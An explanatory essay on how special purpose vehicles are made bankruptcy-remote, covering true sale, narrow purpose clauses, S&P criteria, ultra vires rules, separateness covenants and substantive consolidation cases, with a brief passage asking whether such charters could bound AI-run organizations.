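# Special purpose vehicles as a model for bounding AI-run organizations

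## What a special purpose vehicle is and why lenders ask for one

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company, partnership or trust that another firm sets up for a single purpose, usually to own a set of assets, borrow against them and repay the debt from what they earn. Many lawyers call it a "special purpose entity" (SPE). The form developed in American finance over more than forty years, as lawyers and credit rating agencies worked out which restrictions made such an entity safe to lend to. *Bankruptcy Remoteness*, a 2022 white paper by McDonald, Archambault and colleagues from a committee of the American Bar Association, lists these restrictions: a narrow purpose, a cap on debt, a director with no tie to the parent, and strict separation from the parent's affairs.

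A typical deal has five parties. The sponsor is the firm that creates the SPV and usually transfers assets to it. The SPV owns the assets but has no staff, so a servicer (often the sponsor again) sends out the bills, collects the payments and follows up on late ones. A trustee receives the cash and pays it out in the order the contracts set. The investors are the lenders. They fund the deal by buying notes, which are bonds that the SPV issues, and most of the deal's restrictions exist to reassure them.

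### What bankruptcy does to a lender

An investor could simply lend to the sponsor and take the same assets as collateral. The trouble with that comes when the sponsor fails.

In the United States, a failing company usually tries to reorganize under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, and it generally keeps control of its business while it does so. Filing triggers an "automatic stay", a freeze on collection. Under the statute, published on the government's govinfo site, creditors cannot sue over old debts, take "property of the estate" (what the bankrupt company owns) or enforce a lien against it. Congress imposed the freeze because, according to the notes to the statute on govinfo, the creditors who moved first would otherwise be paid at the expense of the rest. A lender with good collateral is the creditor who would have moved first, so it loses the most from the freeze.

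The lender then has to wait. According to U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, the federal judiciary's guide to the procedure, only the company may propose a plan for paying creditors during the first 120 days, a judge can extend that period to 18 months, and a case can run for many years. Meanwhile the company may keep using the collateral, and it may spend the cash the collateral generates if the court finds that the lender has "adequate protection" against a fall in the value of its claim. The company can also borrow from a new lender by offering it priority over existing unsecured creditors, and it can reverse some payments it made in the 90 days before filing. At the end, the court may impose a plan over the lender's objection (a "cram-down"), in which case the lender receives payments over time instead of its collateral.

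A secured lender earns interest during the freeze only if its collateral is worth more than the debt, and only out of that excess. The Supreme Court settled this in 1988 in *United Savings Association v. Timbers of Inwood Forest*, which FindLaw reproduces. The owner of a Houston apartment project owed its lender about $4.37 million, and the building was worth at most $4.25 million. A bankruptcy judge ordered the owner to pay the lender 12% a year on that value for the delay, or roughly half a million dollars annually. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the lender was not entitled to these payments, because its collateral was worth less than the debt.

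### A car lender fails

A hypothetical car lender holds $100 million of loans to drivers, and investors will put up $90 million against them. *Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization*, a study by the economists Gorton and Souleles (2007) of how these vehicles work and why firms use them, gives illustrative yearly rates for credit cards. Those rates work well enough for this example: the loans yield 18%, the investors earn 7%, servicing costs 2% and bad debts come to 5%.

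Without an SPV, the investors lend $90 million directly to the car company, with the drivers' loans as collateral. If the company goes bankrupt, the drivers keep paying it, and the investors can neither collect from the drivers nor sell the loans. Interest on $90 million at 7% is $6.3 million a year, so the $10 million cushion covers about 19 months of interest if the loans hold their value. If the bankruptcy case takes two years, the investors are owed $12.6 million of interest and can recover at most $10 million of it.

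The investors would do much worse if the loans were worth $85 million on the day of the filing, which is plausible for a lender that has just collapsed. Because the loans would be worth less than the debt, the investors would earn no interest for the two years, and $5 million of their principal would become an ordinary unsecured claim that ranks equally with the landlord's. The Supreme Court pointed out in *Timbers* that judges had often lifted the freeze within a year where the company had no realistic prospect of recovery. But a judge may keep the freeze on collateral that the company needs in order to recover, and a car lender can hardly reorganize without its car loans.

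Now put an SPV in the middle. The car lender sells the $100 million of loans to the SPV. The SPV raises $90 million by issuing notes and hands that cash to the lender. For the other $10 million the lender gets no cash. It contributes that part as capital and keeps a "residual", the right to whatever remains after the noteholders have their money. In an ordinary year, leaving aside the principal that drivers repay, the trustee's arithmetic looks like this:

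| One year of the SPV | $ million |
|---|---|
| Interest from drivers | 18.0 |
| Servicer's fee | −2.0 |
| Interest to noteholders (7% of 90) | −6.3 |
| Covering loans that default | −5.0 |
| Left over | 4.7 |

Practitioners call the last line excess spread. The trustee pays it to the sponsor or holds it in a reserve, depending on the contract.

When the car lender fails, its bankruptcy estate contains the residual but not the loans, because it sold them. The freeze covers the estate's property, so it does not apply to the loans. Someone has to take over the servicing, since the lender was probably doing it. Otherwise the cash is paid out as before, and the noteholders receive their $6.3 million and, as drivers pay down their loans, their principal. For credit card deals, Gorton and Souleles list the sponsor's insolvency among the events that trigger "early amortization", which repays investors'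 principal ahead of schedule.

The noteholders still bear the risk that drivers don't pay. If defaults jump from $5 million to $12 million in the year of the collapse, the $9.7 million of interest left after paying the servicer and the noteholders absorbs most of the losses. The other $2.3 million comes out of the $10 million cushion, so the notes are still sound. But if the pool is really worth only $85 million, the noteholders are short by $5 million here too, and they are in one respect worse off than the direct lenders, who could claim that shortfall from the car company's other assets. The SPV protects the noteholders from the freeze and from the lost interest and haggling that come with it.

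### Sale, remoteness and orphans

All of this depends on a court agreeing that the car lender sold the loans. A **true sale** takes the assets out of the seller's bankruptcy estate, unlike a loan secured by them. Judges look beyond the contract's label to who carries the risk, and in particular to "recourse", the buyer's right to go back to the seller if the assets perform poorly. The more recourse there is, the more the deal resembles a loan, although Gorton and Souleles note that courts disagree on how much weight to give it.

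The car lender's residual is a problem here because it leaves the seller bearing the risk of the first losses. Deal lawyers commonly respond with two SPVs. The lender transfers the loans to a first vehicle that it owns outright, partly as a sale and partly as a contribution of capital. That vehicle transfers them to a second one, which issues the notes. McDonald and colleagues say the second transfer is most likely a secured loan in substance. It is the first transfer that has to stand up as a sale, because it separates the loans from the company that might fail.

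An SPV is **bankruptcy-remote** when its designers have made it unlikely to enter bankruptcy, whether through its own debts or its parent's. Cadwalader's *Special Purpose Entities* (2021), a law firm's fact sheet for lenders, covers both risks in its definition of an SPE. The parent's failure should not bankrupt the SPV, and the SPV's contracts restrict its business and borrowing so that it cannot get into much financial trouble by itself. American courts will not enforce a company's bare promise never to file for bankruptcy, so the designers instead remove the reasons it might file.

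Experts disagree about how well this works. Gorton and Souleles write that SPVs cannot in practice go bankrupt. McDonald and colleagues, lawyers writing fifteen years later with more court decisions to draw on, warn that a bankruptcy court is not guaranteed to uphold the terms, and that judges have overridden some of them. Their view is safer to rely on, since "remote" means only that bankruptcy is unlikely.

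In the example, the car lender owns the first SPV. An **orphan vehicle** has no operating firm as its owner. Instead, a trustee holds its shares on trust, often for a charity or a stated purpose. Sponsors often set up these vehicles in the Cayman Islands, Bermuda or the British Virgin Islands, where trust law and tax rules suit the arrangement. The sponsor may arrange the whole deal and continue to service the assets without owning the company that holds them.

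### A real car lender

Tricolor, a Texas company that sold used cars and lent to buyers with poor credit, went bankrupt in September 2025. It had used SPVs much as in the example, but with an extra stage. According to an investors' lawsuit summarized in Cadwalader's *Colorblind?* (2026), one set of SPVs bought the car loans with money borrowed short-term from banks. Trusts then issued notes to investors and used the proceeds to buy the loans from those SPVs, which repaid the banks and bought more loans. According to the SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, Tricolor raised more than $1.9 billion from such notes, and over $945 million of principal was still outstanding when it failed.

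The noteholders allege that the trusts have paid them nothing since Tricolor's bankruptcy, and that notes which had traded at or above face value fell below 10% of it. Both they and the SEC say this happened because Tricolor had pledged the same loans twice. The noteholders' complaint cites a forensic analysis in which the bankruptcy trustee found 31,408 double-pledged loans and 6,960 loans that did not exist. Together these made up about $683 million of the $2.2 billion in loans that the trusts were supposed to have bought.

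Replacing the servicer was also slow. Sanli (2025), in *Vervent Assumes Active Servicing of Tricolor Portfolio*, reported that the outside firm Vervent had taken over most of the roughly 100,000 loans by mid-October. The rating agency KBRA (2025) noted that Vervent could draw on certain accounts only with written approval from the trust bank Wilmington Trust and other creditors. KBRA added that Vervent was still reconciling Tricolor's data and would probably miss the September report. KBRA downgraded all 34 of its outstanding ratings on the notes.

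The reasoning in the $100 million example still holds, but it depends on the assumption that the loans exist and that only the SPV has bought them. Unless someone else checks, the sponsor's records are the only evidence of what an SPV with no staff owns.

### Where lenders use them, and at what price

The car loan deal is a securitization, which turns a pool of loans or bills into notes that investors can trade. Securitization is the largest of the three main uses of special purpose vehicles. Gorton and Souleles put the value of such notes in the United States, excluding mortgages, at almost $1.8 trillion in 2004.

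In commercial mortgage lending, the SPV typically owns a single building and borrows against it. Often the SPV buys the building from a third party rather than from the sponsor. The lender wants the rent from an office block in Ohio to depend on that block, not on how the owner's hotels are doing elsewhere. In project finance, investors fund something like a power plant or a toll road through a company that exists only to build and run it, and they expect to be repaid from the project's revenue.

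In each case, the lender benefits because it can judge one set of assets and ignore most of what else might happen to the sponsor. Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, describes this in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Bankruptcy-Remote Structuring* as a reallocation of risk. Investors take on the risks of the assets but few of those of the affiliates, so they accept a lower return and the sponsor can raise money more cheaply. Gorton and Souleles argue that the saving comes largely from bankruptcy costs that the SPV's lenders need not price in, although they also find that investors charge more when the sponsor is weak. The saving must be weighed against the cost of setting up the vehicle and, in some structures, the loss of a tax deduction for interest. Schwarcz adds that these deals can harm outsiders by weakening lenders' incentive to monitor and adding to the risk of a financial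 crisis. He does not claim to know whether the public benefits of securitization outweigh its costs.

### "Robot firms"

Gorton and Souleles describe typical SPVs as "essentially robot firms". Nobody works at one, it has no physical location, and it makes no substantive economic decisions, because its founding documents specify in advance what happens to every dollar. SPVs were designed this way partly for accounting reasons. Under the American standard then in force, a sponsor could keep such a vehicle's debt off its own books only if the documents specified all of the vehicle's permitted activities and left it nothing to decide. The description fits a trust full of credit card bills better than it fits a company that runs a toll road, because somebody has to decide when to resurface the road.

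Their robot is a rulebook that a trustee follows, not artificial intelligence, but the phrase can now be read more literally. In an AI-run organization, AI systems would make the day-to-day decisions instead of people. Such an organization might have as few employees as an SPV but make as many decisions as any other business. The people it acted for would want to know about drift, meaning any movement of its conduct away from what they had directed, and for that they would need a statement of what it was supposed to do. Most company charters are of little help, since a typical American one permits any lawful business and so rules out very little. An SPV's charter names one activity, and lenders, trustees and rating agencies have their own reasons to check that the vehicle keeps to it. It is an open question whether limits that specific, checked by outsiders, would still hold for an organization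 that makes decisions all day.

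## Charters that restrict a company to one activity

A limited liability company (LLC) is a form of company whose owners write most of its internal rules. Delaware Code's *Nature of business permitted; powers* (2024) allows an LLC to carry on "any lawful business, purpose or activity" except banking, so an LLC that owns an office block can also open a restaurant. Founders who want a narrower company have to write the restriction into the **purpose clause** of its charter.

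*Bankruptcy Remote Entities in Commercial Real Estate Transactions* (Facciolo and Knight, 2015), a guide for property lawyers, gives typical wording for an SPV that owns a building. The clause first allows the SPV to "own, maintain, operate, lease" the property, and the drafter can add "acquire" if the SPV has yet to buy it. The next words, "the real property", impose the main restriction because they refer only to the building that the documents identify. Besides that building, the SPV may own only the equipment and other movable property that the documents name.

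The catch-all that follows permits "any lawful act or activity", as an ordinary charter does, but only if the act is "related or incidental to and necessary, convenient or advisable for" owning the property. On a strict reading, the "and" creates two tests, so the act must relate to the building and also help with owning it. The clause ends by naming the loan as a permitted act, so nobody can argue later that the SPV had no power to sign the mortgage.

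A charter that restricts a company to one activity practically needs a catch-all clause, because even a long list of permitted activities would miss something. A company that owns a building, for example, needs a roofer, an insurer and sometimes a lawyer to evict a tenant. Delaware law supplies a catch-all even if the charter doesn't. Under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation has whatever incidental powers are "necessary or convenient" to the business in its charter, and Delaware Code's *Nature of business permitted; powers* (2020) has matching language for LLCs.

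The phrase "convenient or advisable" causes difficulty because it leaves much to the manager's judgment. Suppose the café on the ground floor closes, and the manager decides that the SPV will run it until a new tenant is found. An empty shopfront puts off other tenants, so the manager can argue that running the café is advisable for owning the building. But a café has cooks, food suppliers and customers who may fall ill, any of whom could end up with a claim against the SPV. The lender would object that it never agreed to share the borrower with them. Both arguments are reasonable, since the clause clearly rules out a hotel in another city but doesn't settle whether the SPV may run a café in its own building.

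A statute can also broaden a purpose clause beyond what its drafter expected. If a Delaware corporation guarantees the debts of a parent that owns all its stock, the corporation statute treats the guaranty as "necessary or convenient" to the corporation's own business. Such a guaranty is especially harmful for an SPV because it exposes the SPV's assets to the parent's failure, the risk the lender wanted to avoid. A lender to an SPV in corporate form therefore needs an express ban on these guaranties in addition to the purpose clause.

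### What a rating agency looks for

A restricted purpose is one of seven characteristics that S&P Global Ratings, a large credit rating agency, considers when judging whether an SPV is bankruptcy-remote (*Asset Isolation And Special-Purpose Entity Methodology*, 2017).

| Characteristic | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|
| Restricted objects and powers | Claims arising from unrelated business |
| Limits on debt | Creditors forcing the SPV into bankruptcy |
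| Independent directors | A bankruptcy filing for the parent's convenience |
| Limits on merger or reorganization | Combination with a company that is not an SPV |
| Limits on amending the charter | The owner rewriting the other restrictions |
| Separateness | A court pulling the SPV into its parent's bankruptcy |
| Security interests over the assets | Other creditors using bankruptcy to reach the assets |

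Giving the noteholders first claim on everything the SPV owns leaves other creditors with little to gain by pushing it into bankruptcy.

S&P uses the list as a guide. It calls bankruptcy remoteness a matter of opinion, and no single characteristic decides the outcome. Strength in one characteristic can make up for a gap in another. In Australia and New Zealand, for example, a security interest over all the SPV's assets, combined with orphan ownership, gives S&P similar comfort to having an independent director.

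These criteria do not apply to American deals, which S&P was still assessing in 2017 under a group of separate articles, most of them from 2006. S&P Global's *Data Center Securitizations* (2024), which sets out how the agency rates notes backed by data centers, lists both the 2017 document and a newer American one dated May 15, 2019, so the two sets have continued side by side. S&P also uses separate criteria, from 2002, to judge the remoteness of SPVs in the Cayman Islands, a common domicile for orphan vehicles. *Structured Finance Criteria Introduced for Cayman Islands Special-Purpose Entities* (Vernier, Dawson and Bell, 2002) describes those as mostly identical to the agency's general criteria. The restrictions that Facciolo and Knight describe in American property lending are also close to the seven listed here. The list is therefore a fair guide to American practice, though a rating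 committee would apply a different text.

### Limits on activity, debt, merger and amendment

Four of the seven limit what the SPV can do or become. The purpose clause comes first because claims against a company arise from its activities, such as when somebody lends it money, delivers goods to it or is injured on its premises. A company that only owns a building, or only holds car loans, gives fewer people a reason to sue it. S&P does not automatically disqualify an SPV that plans some unrelated business, but considers how that business would affect the SPV's cash and its ability to pay the notes.

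A purpose clause does not, however, remove debts from a company's earlier business. Cadwalader warns lenders about "recycled" SPVs, companies that did other business before the current deal and may still owe money from that business. The firm advises lenders to make the borrower state that it has kept to SPV restrictions since its formation, and to treat a false statement as a default.

**Debt limits** address creditors who lend to the SPV or sell to it on credit. An unpaid creditor may try to force the company into bankruptcy, so each new creditor adds to the risk. S&P accepts some extra borrowing, including debt that ranks below the rated notes and debt with the same rating as the notes. It also accepts a new series of notes with its own pool of assets, provided the new noteholders cannot reach the old pool.

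S&P also looks for two promises from creditors. In a "non-petition" clause, they agree not to start or join bankruptcy proceedings against the SPV. In a "limited recourse" clause, they agree to be repaid only from the assets behind the debt, in the order the contracts set. Neither promise is certain to be enforceable everywhere, and S&P notes that a Japanese court might accept a bankruptcy petition from a creditor who had promised not to file one. The promises also bind only those who sign them, which would not include, for example, a pedestrian injured by a falling shop sign. Protection against claims of that kind has to come from the purpose clause, which keeps the SPV's activities few.

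A property SPV cannot avoid debt altogether. At the least, it owes suppliers such as cleaners for work they have already done. Facciolo and Knight describe the usual compromise, which lets the SPV owe a limited amount to its suppliers but bars it from taking out another loan or giving anyone else a lien on its assets. Owners who want to borrow more use "mezzanine" financing, in which a second SPV owns all of the first and borrows by pledging that ownership as collateral. If the second SPV defaults, its lender can take over the company that owns the building but cannot foreclose on the building. The debt limit therefore applies only to the company that holds the property, and the rest of the owner's group can still borrow.

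**Merger limits** matter because the company that survives a merger takes on the debts of both. Without them, an SPV with one building and one loan could merge with its owner's failing hotel chain, and the hotels' creditors would then have claims against the company that owns the building. S&P is also concerned about other transactions that could have the same result, such as a reorganization, a sale of the assets or another company's purchase of the SPV's shares.

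American property lenders usually insist on approving any transfer of ownership. In some states, an owner can avoid a tax on property sales by selling the company that holds the building instead of the building itself. Facciolo and Knight write that the lender's separateness rules for SPVs often impede such a sale, and they consider this the borrower's best argument against strict compliance.

**Amendment limits** protect the charter's other limits. A company's owners can normally change its charter, so without this limit they could delete the purpose clause whenever they wanted to break it. S&P considers whether the SPV is barred from amending its charter while the rated debt is outstanding. American property deals are less strict and let the SPV amend the provisions that keep it bankruptcy-remote if the lender consents. Once the loan has been securitized, a rating agency must also confirm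 that the change will not lower its ratings. European deals sometimes instead give an independent shareholder a "golden share", whose vote is required for any amendment.

### When an SPV signs the wrong contract

Suppose an SPV owns an office block in Ohio worth $30 million, with a $20 million mortgage, and its manager also runs the owner's hotels. The manager signs a $3 million order in the SPV's name for kitchen equipment for a hotel in Florida. This purchase is not "incidental" to owning the office block under any reading of the word. The supplier delivers the equipment, the hotel business runs out of money, and the supplier bills the SPV. Does the SPV have to pay?

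For much of American history, a company could refuse to honor a contract that fell outside the powers in its charter. According to Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, state legislatures originally created each corporation by a separate law, which set out its powers. An act outside those powers was **ultra vires** (Latin for "beyond the powers") and traditionally void. Even gifts to charity were once ultra vires, according to Open Casebook. A careful supplier would have had to read the customer's charter and guess how a judge would interpret it, and a company could get out of a bad bargain because it had breached its own charter.

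Modern statutes have largely abolished this result for corporations. Under section 124 of Delaware's corporation law, no act of a corporation is invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it. The *Ultra vires* section of the District of Columbia Code has much the same rule. If the Ohio SPV is a Delaware corporation, the supplier can hold it to the order despite the purpose clause.

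The clause still has some legal effect, because section 124 keeps three kinds of lawsuit:

- A stockholder can ask a court to stop the act. If the corporation has already signed a contract, the court may set it aside where that is fair and all the parties are before it. The court can compensate the other side for its losses, but not for the profit it expected to make.
- The corporation can sue the officer or director responsible for the damage.
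- The state's attorney general can sue to stop the unauthorized business or dissolve the corporation.

None of these is much use to the mortgage lender, which the purpose clause protects but which is not on the list. The only stockholder is the owner, who wanted the ovens and is unlikely to object to them. The SPV could sue its manager, but the owner controls the SPV unless a bankruptcy trustee or receiver takes over. The attorney general of Delaware probably would not make the case a priority.

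Even a stockholder who objects may act too late to undo a charter violation. In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012), a stockholder in a Delaware case claimed that a merger had violated the company's charter. According to a post on the Widener Law blog, the court held that section 124 barred the attempt to invalidate the merger because the stockholder had never asked the court to stop it, but let a claim go forward against the directors for approving it. The ruling surprised the post's writer, who had understood section 124 to cover only ultra vires claims. If the court's reading is right, a ban on mergers in a corporate SPV's charter may prevent a merger only if someone sues in time.

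Most property SPVs are LLCs, though, and the answer is less clear for them because section 124 is part of the corporation statute. Cadwalader advises lenders to put the restrictions in the borrower's charter so that any breach will be "ultra vires (void)" under local law. That advice does not fit a Delaware corporation, but it is better supported for an LLC. *An Act To Amend Chapter 18, Title 6 Of The Delaware Code* (2021) created a procedure for ratifying LLC acts that would otherwise be void, which legislators would hardly have needed if such acts were always valid.

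The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets the people who would have to approve an amendment to the LLC's agreement ratify an act. So if the lender can veto amendments to the purpose clause, it probably has a say in whether the SPV can ratify the order for the ovens. If it refuses, the supplier might lose, and the lender might be rid of an unwelcome creditor. But few lenders would want a $20 million loan to depend on winning that argument.

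Lenders rely on their own contracts instead. Cadwalader recommends repeating the charter's restrictions in the loan agreement and making a breach an "event of default". That typically allows the lender to demand the whole $20 million at once and to take the building if the SPV cannot pay. An LLC's charter often also makes the lender a "third-party beneficiary", which lets it enforce the bankruptcy-remote provisions itself even though it is not an owner.

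The bigger threat to the owner is personal liability. These loans are usually "nonrecourse", meaning that if the building is worth less than the debt, the lender cannot ordinarily pursue the owner for the difference. But the loan documents list exceptions, and the owner or an affiliate signs a guaranty to cover them. Facciolo and Knight report that a breach of the separateness covenants often makes the guarantor liable for the entire loan. Cadwalader recommends an indemnity for a breach of any SPV covenant, including the limit on activities. An indemnity normally covers only the lender's losses from the breach.

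In the Ohio example, suppose a slump in the office market cuts the building's value to $16 million. Without a breach, the owner can give the building to the lender, and the lender loses $4 million. If the order for the ovens has triggered full recourse, the guarantor owes that $4 million, even though the ovens had nothing to do with the slump. If the order has triggered only an indemnity, the guarantor might owe little more than the legal bills from the dispute with the supplier. Facciolo and Knight advise borrowers' lawyers to negotiate the wording, because a minor slip could otherwise cost the owner as much as a serious breach.

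The lender's remedies do not cancel the order. If the contract is valid, the supplier has a claim against the SPV and has signed no non-petition promise, which makes it the kind of creditor the purpose clause was meant to keep out. The loan agreement deters the people who could cause this by making it expensive for them, but only if the guarantor has money to lose and the lender finds out.

A charter's purpose clause is much more weakly enforced when the corporation has no lender, because nobody can call a default and no guarantor has anything at stake. If the owner and the company's managers both accept a breach of the clause, only the attorney general can challenge it under section 124.

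## Separateness covenants and the risk of being merged with the parent

Limits on activity and debt keep an SPV from acquiring troublesome creditors of its own, but they don't stop a judge from deciding that the SPV and its bankrupt parent were really one business. American bankruptcy judges can order **substantive consolidation**, which pools the assets and debts of separate companies and pays all their creditors from the pool.

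McDonald and colleagues illustrate the effect with two companies. A solvent SPV has $2 million in assets and $1 million in debts, and an insolvent affiliate has $2 million in assets and $4 million in debts. If they stay separate, the SPV's creditors recover everything and the affiliate's creditors recover 50 cents on the dollar. If a judge merges them, $4 million in assets must cover $5 million in debts, so every creditor recovers 80 cents on the dollar. The SPV's creditors lose $200,000, and its owner loses the $1 million that would have been left after the SPV's debts were paid. If the owner is the insolvent affiliate, its creditors could have reached that $1 million anyway through its shares in the SPV, so their whole gain from the merger is the $200,000 that the SPV's creditors lose.

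In a 2017 Delaware case about a grocery chain, creditors of the holding company argued that consolidation would cut their recovery from 100% to 21% and raise the recovery of creditors of the companies that ran the stores from nothing to 20%. A lender with a lien on the SPV's assets may keep its priority, but consolidation can still bring those assets under the automatic stay.

### What the covenants let a court find

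A **separateness covenant** is a promise to keep the SPV's money, records, name and decisions apart from those of its parent and affiliates. The model clauses in Facciolo and Knight's *Separateness Covenants* (2017) run to 36 items, although the guide concedes that some of them have more to do with credit risk than with separateness. The core promises produce evidence that a court may need years later:

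| Covenant | Fact it creates for a court |
|---|---|
| Keep separate bank accounts and never mix funds | Each dollar has a known owner |
| Keep separate books and financial statements | An accountant can list each company's assets and debts |
| Use its own name, stationery, invoices and checks | Creditors could see which company they were dealing with |
| Correct any known misunderstanding about its identity | A creditor cannot easily claim that it thought the two were one |
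| Give no guarantees or collateral for affiliates' debts | The parent's creditors had no promise of the SPV's assets |
| Pay a fair share of common overheads | The SPV paid its own way |
| Deal with affiliates on market terms | Transfers between them were real transactions |
| Follow company formalities | The SPV made its decisions as a company in its own right |

The clauses permit some sharing within a corporate group. For example, an SPV's figures can appear in its parent's consolidated accounts if a note explains that the SPV's assets are not available to pay the parent's debts. A property manager can act as the SPV's agent in handling its bank account, but other affiliates cannot have independent access to the account.

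McDonald and colleagues list seven factors that judges weigh when deciding whether two companies are substantially the same. The covenants address most of them, including mixed funds, guarantees between affiliates and undocumented transfers. Common ownership is another factor, and no covenant can remove it when the parent owns the SPV outright. The SPV also has to keep its covenants, since a judge will look at how it behaved as well as what its charter required.

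### Two bakeries

The Bankruptcy Code does not expressly authorize substantive consolidation. Judges developed the remedy, mostly after a 1941 Supreme Court decision. One of the two leading tests comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *In Re Augie/Restivo Baking Co., Ltd* (1988).

Union Savings Bank had lent one of them, Augie's, about $2.1 million against its property on Long Island. In November 1984 it lent another $300,000 against the bakery's inventory, equipment and unpaid customer bills, without knowing that Augie's was negotiating with Restivo, a bakery in Queens. Restivo then acquired all of Augie's stock, moved its production into Augie's plant, renamed itself Augie/Restivo and kept a single set of books. But nobody dissolved Augie's or transferred its property, so Union's borrower still existed and owned the plant. Restivo's own bank, Manufacturers Hanover, went on lending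 to the combined business and had advanced about $2.7 million by March 1986.

Creditors forced both companies into bankruptcy the next month. The companies later agreed to sell their assets to another bakery. Union could apparently have blocked that plan for Augie's, so the companies asked the judge to consolidate the two cases. The judge agreed, and a district court affirmed. Under consolidation, Union's mortgage would have kept its priority, but its $300,000 loan would have ranked behind the $2.7 million owed to Manufacturers Hanover.

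The Second Circuit reversed. Under its test, a court asks whether creditors treated the companies as a single economic unit and did not rely on their separate identity, or whether the companies' affairs are so entangled that consolidation will benefit all creditors. Union had lent to Augie's before Augie's had any relationship with Restivo, and Manufacturers Hanover knew the companies were legally separate. The companies kept a single set of books, which would breach almost any separateness covenant, but Union still kept the benefit of having lent to one company on that company's credit.

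### Owens Corning's guarantees

The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, took a similar approach in a much larger case. Owens Corning, a maker of building materials, wanted to buy another company in 1997 but faced growing asbestos claims and had a poor credit rating. A group of banks lent it $2 billion without collateral, on the condition that its larger American subsidiaries guarantee the debt. The guarantees gave the banks a direct claim on those subsidiaries that Owens Corning's other creditors did not have.

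Owens Corning and 17 subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. The company and some of its creditors proposed a plan that would treat the group as one company when paying creditors. The plan would cancel the subsidiaries' guarantees to the banks but leave the subsidiaries in existence. According to Proskauer's *Third Circuit Rejects Substantive Consolidation in Owens Corning*, the banks estimated that this would cost them as much as $1 billion. A district judge approved the consolidation in 2004, finding "substantial identity" between the companies and predicting that their finances would be very hard to untangle.

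The appeals court reversed. Judge Ambro, in *In re Owens Corning* (2005), held that anyone who seeks consolidation without consent must prove one of two things:

- Before the bankruptcy, the companies disregarded their separateness so significantly that creditors relied on the breakdown and treated them as one.
- After the filing, their assets and debts are so scrambled that separating them is prohibitively expensive and hurts all creditors.

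A creditor can defeat the first argument by proving that consolidation would harm it and that it actually relied on the companies being separate.

The evidence against consolidation was much like the kind that separateness covenants create. For example, the subsidiary that held Owens Corning's patents and other intellectual property had its own employees, bank accounts and logo, and licensed the property back to its parent for royalties. Some transfers between companies in the group carried no interest, and the royalty calculations were open to question. Ambro considered such bookkeeping flaws normal in a large group and could not imagine that correcting them would cost even 1% of the banks' $1.6 billion claim.

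The plan's supporters also argued that the banks could not have relied on the subsidiaries' separateness, because the banks had never obtained separate financial statements for the subsidiaries. Ambro replied that lenders may choose how to assess credit, and that these banks knew a good deal about the subsidiaries' assets and debts. His harshest criticism was that the plan would ignore the subsidiaries when paying the banks but keep them for their tax and liability advantages.

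Both appeals concerned ordinary operating businesses. An SPV that has kept its covenants should be harder to consolidate under the same tests, because its lenders can point to separateness as the stated basis of the loan.

### Where consolidation remains a risk

Courts in the D.C., Ninth and Eleventh Circuits use a looser test, under which a judge may consolidate companies if the benefits "heavily" outweigh the harm. McDonald and colleagues observe that this test, read literally, would almost never permit consolidation, which usually just moves money from one group of creditors to another. In practice, they write, judges declare that the benefits are greater without calculating them, so an SPV in those circuits still risks being merged with its parent.

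Courts can still allow consolidation under the stricter tests. Two years after *Owens Corning*, the Third Circuit upheld the consolidation of three companies in an opinion by Judge Fuentes (2007). The American Bankruptcy Institute describes a case in which a district court found the affairs of 37 companies "hopelessly entangled" and upheld their consolidation, but three related companies stayed separate. A consolidation plan can also let creditors opt out. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *District Court Endorses Opt-Out to Confirm Substantive Consolidation Plans*, Manhattan judge J. Paul Oetken endorsed that structure as a way to satisfy the 1988 test. Courts still use the 1988 decision, and in *Slott v. Smith* (May 2025), a Florida bankruptcy court quoted the Second Circuit's description of consolidation.

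An SPV may have another defense if it is not itself in bankruptcy when its parent fails. Courts disagree about whether they can consolidate a bankrupt company with one that never filed. Ambro noted that several had done so. Burke, Warren, MacKay & Serritella's *Know Your Limits* describes a bankruptcy court that refused, predicting that the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, would not allow it.

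### The lawyers' opinion

Lenders to a new SPV usually ask for a **nonconsolidation opinion**, a letter in which the sponsor's lawyers conclude that a court should not consolidate the SPV with its parent. McDonald and colleagues write that the letter may later help show that investors relied on the SPV's separateness. Owens Corning argued that the banks could not have relied on separateness because they had never asked for such an opinion. Ambro rejected the argument because lawyers customarily write these letters for newly formed financing vehicles, not for companies that have existed for years.

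The lawyers sign the letter when the loan closes, but a court would judge what happened afterwards, so their conclusion depends on assumptions. They assume that the sponsor's account of the SPV's history and ownership is true and that the lender is relying on the SPV's own credit. Most importantly, they assume that the parent and the SPV will keep the separateness covenants until the debt is repaid.

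The owner of the Ohio office block in the earlier example might get a clean opinion and, a year later, start depositing the block's rent in its hotels' bank account. The lawyers' reasoning may still be sound, but it would no longer apply to this SPV. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring after the closing as well.

### LTV Steel's inventory

Even a perfectly separate SPV is of little use if a court decides that the assets never left the parent. The steelmaker LTV sold its inventory and its customers' unpaid bills to two SPVs before it went bankrupt. Neither SPV was in bankruptcy, but a court in northern Ohio issued an order on LTV's use of cash that treated these assets as part of LTV's estate. In 2001 the court refused to modify that order.

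LTV and the other parties then settled, and the court approved an agreement stating that the transfers had been true sales. The court therefore never issued a final ruling against the SPVs. But the SPVs' lenders, who had expected LTV's bankruptcy not to affect the assets, had to negotiate while the order was in force.

McDonald and colleagues cite *LTV Steel* and the later bankruptcy of the mall owner General Growth Properties as evidence that judges may disregard bankruptcy remoteness when an operating company has put its core assets into SPVs. Judges face pressure to do so because a steelmaker that loses its inventory and its customers' payments can hardly keep making steel. Earlier rulings on true sales give lenders limited reassurance. McDonald and colleagues compare six cases with similar facts, none of them a securitization. Courts upheld the sale in two and treated it as a loan in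 four.

### A promise to stay solvent

Separateness covenants can also hurt the people who sign them. In October 2002, the partnership that owned the Cherryland Mall in Michigan borrowed $8.7 million on nonrecourse terms, and David Schostak signed the usual guaranty covering the exceptions to those terms. The loan went into a $685 million loan pool with Wells Fargo as trustee. The partnership missed its payment in August 2009. A year later Wells Fargo foreclosed, bid $6 million for the mall and was left about $2.1 million short. It sued the partnership the next day and later added Schostak as a defendant.

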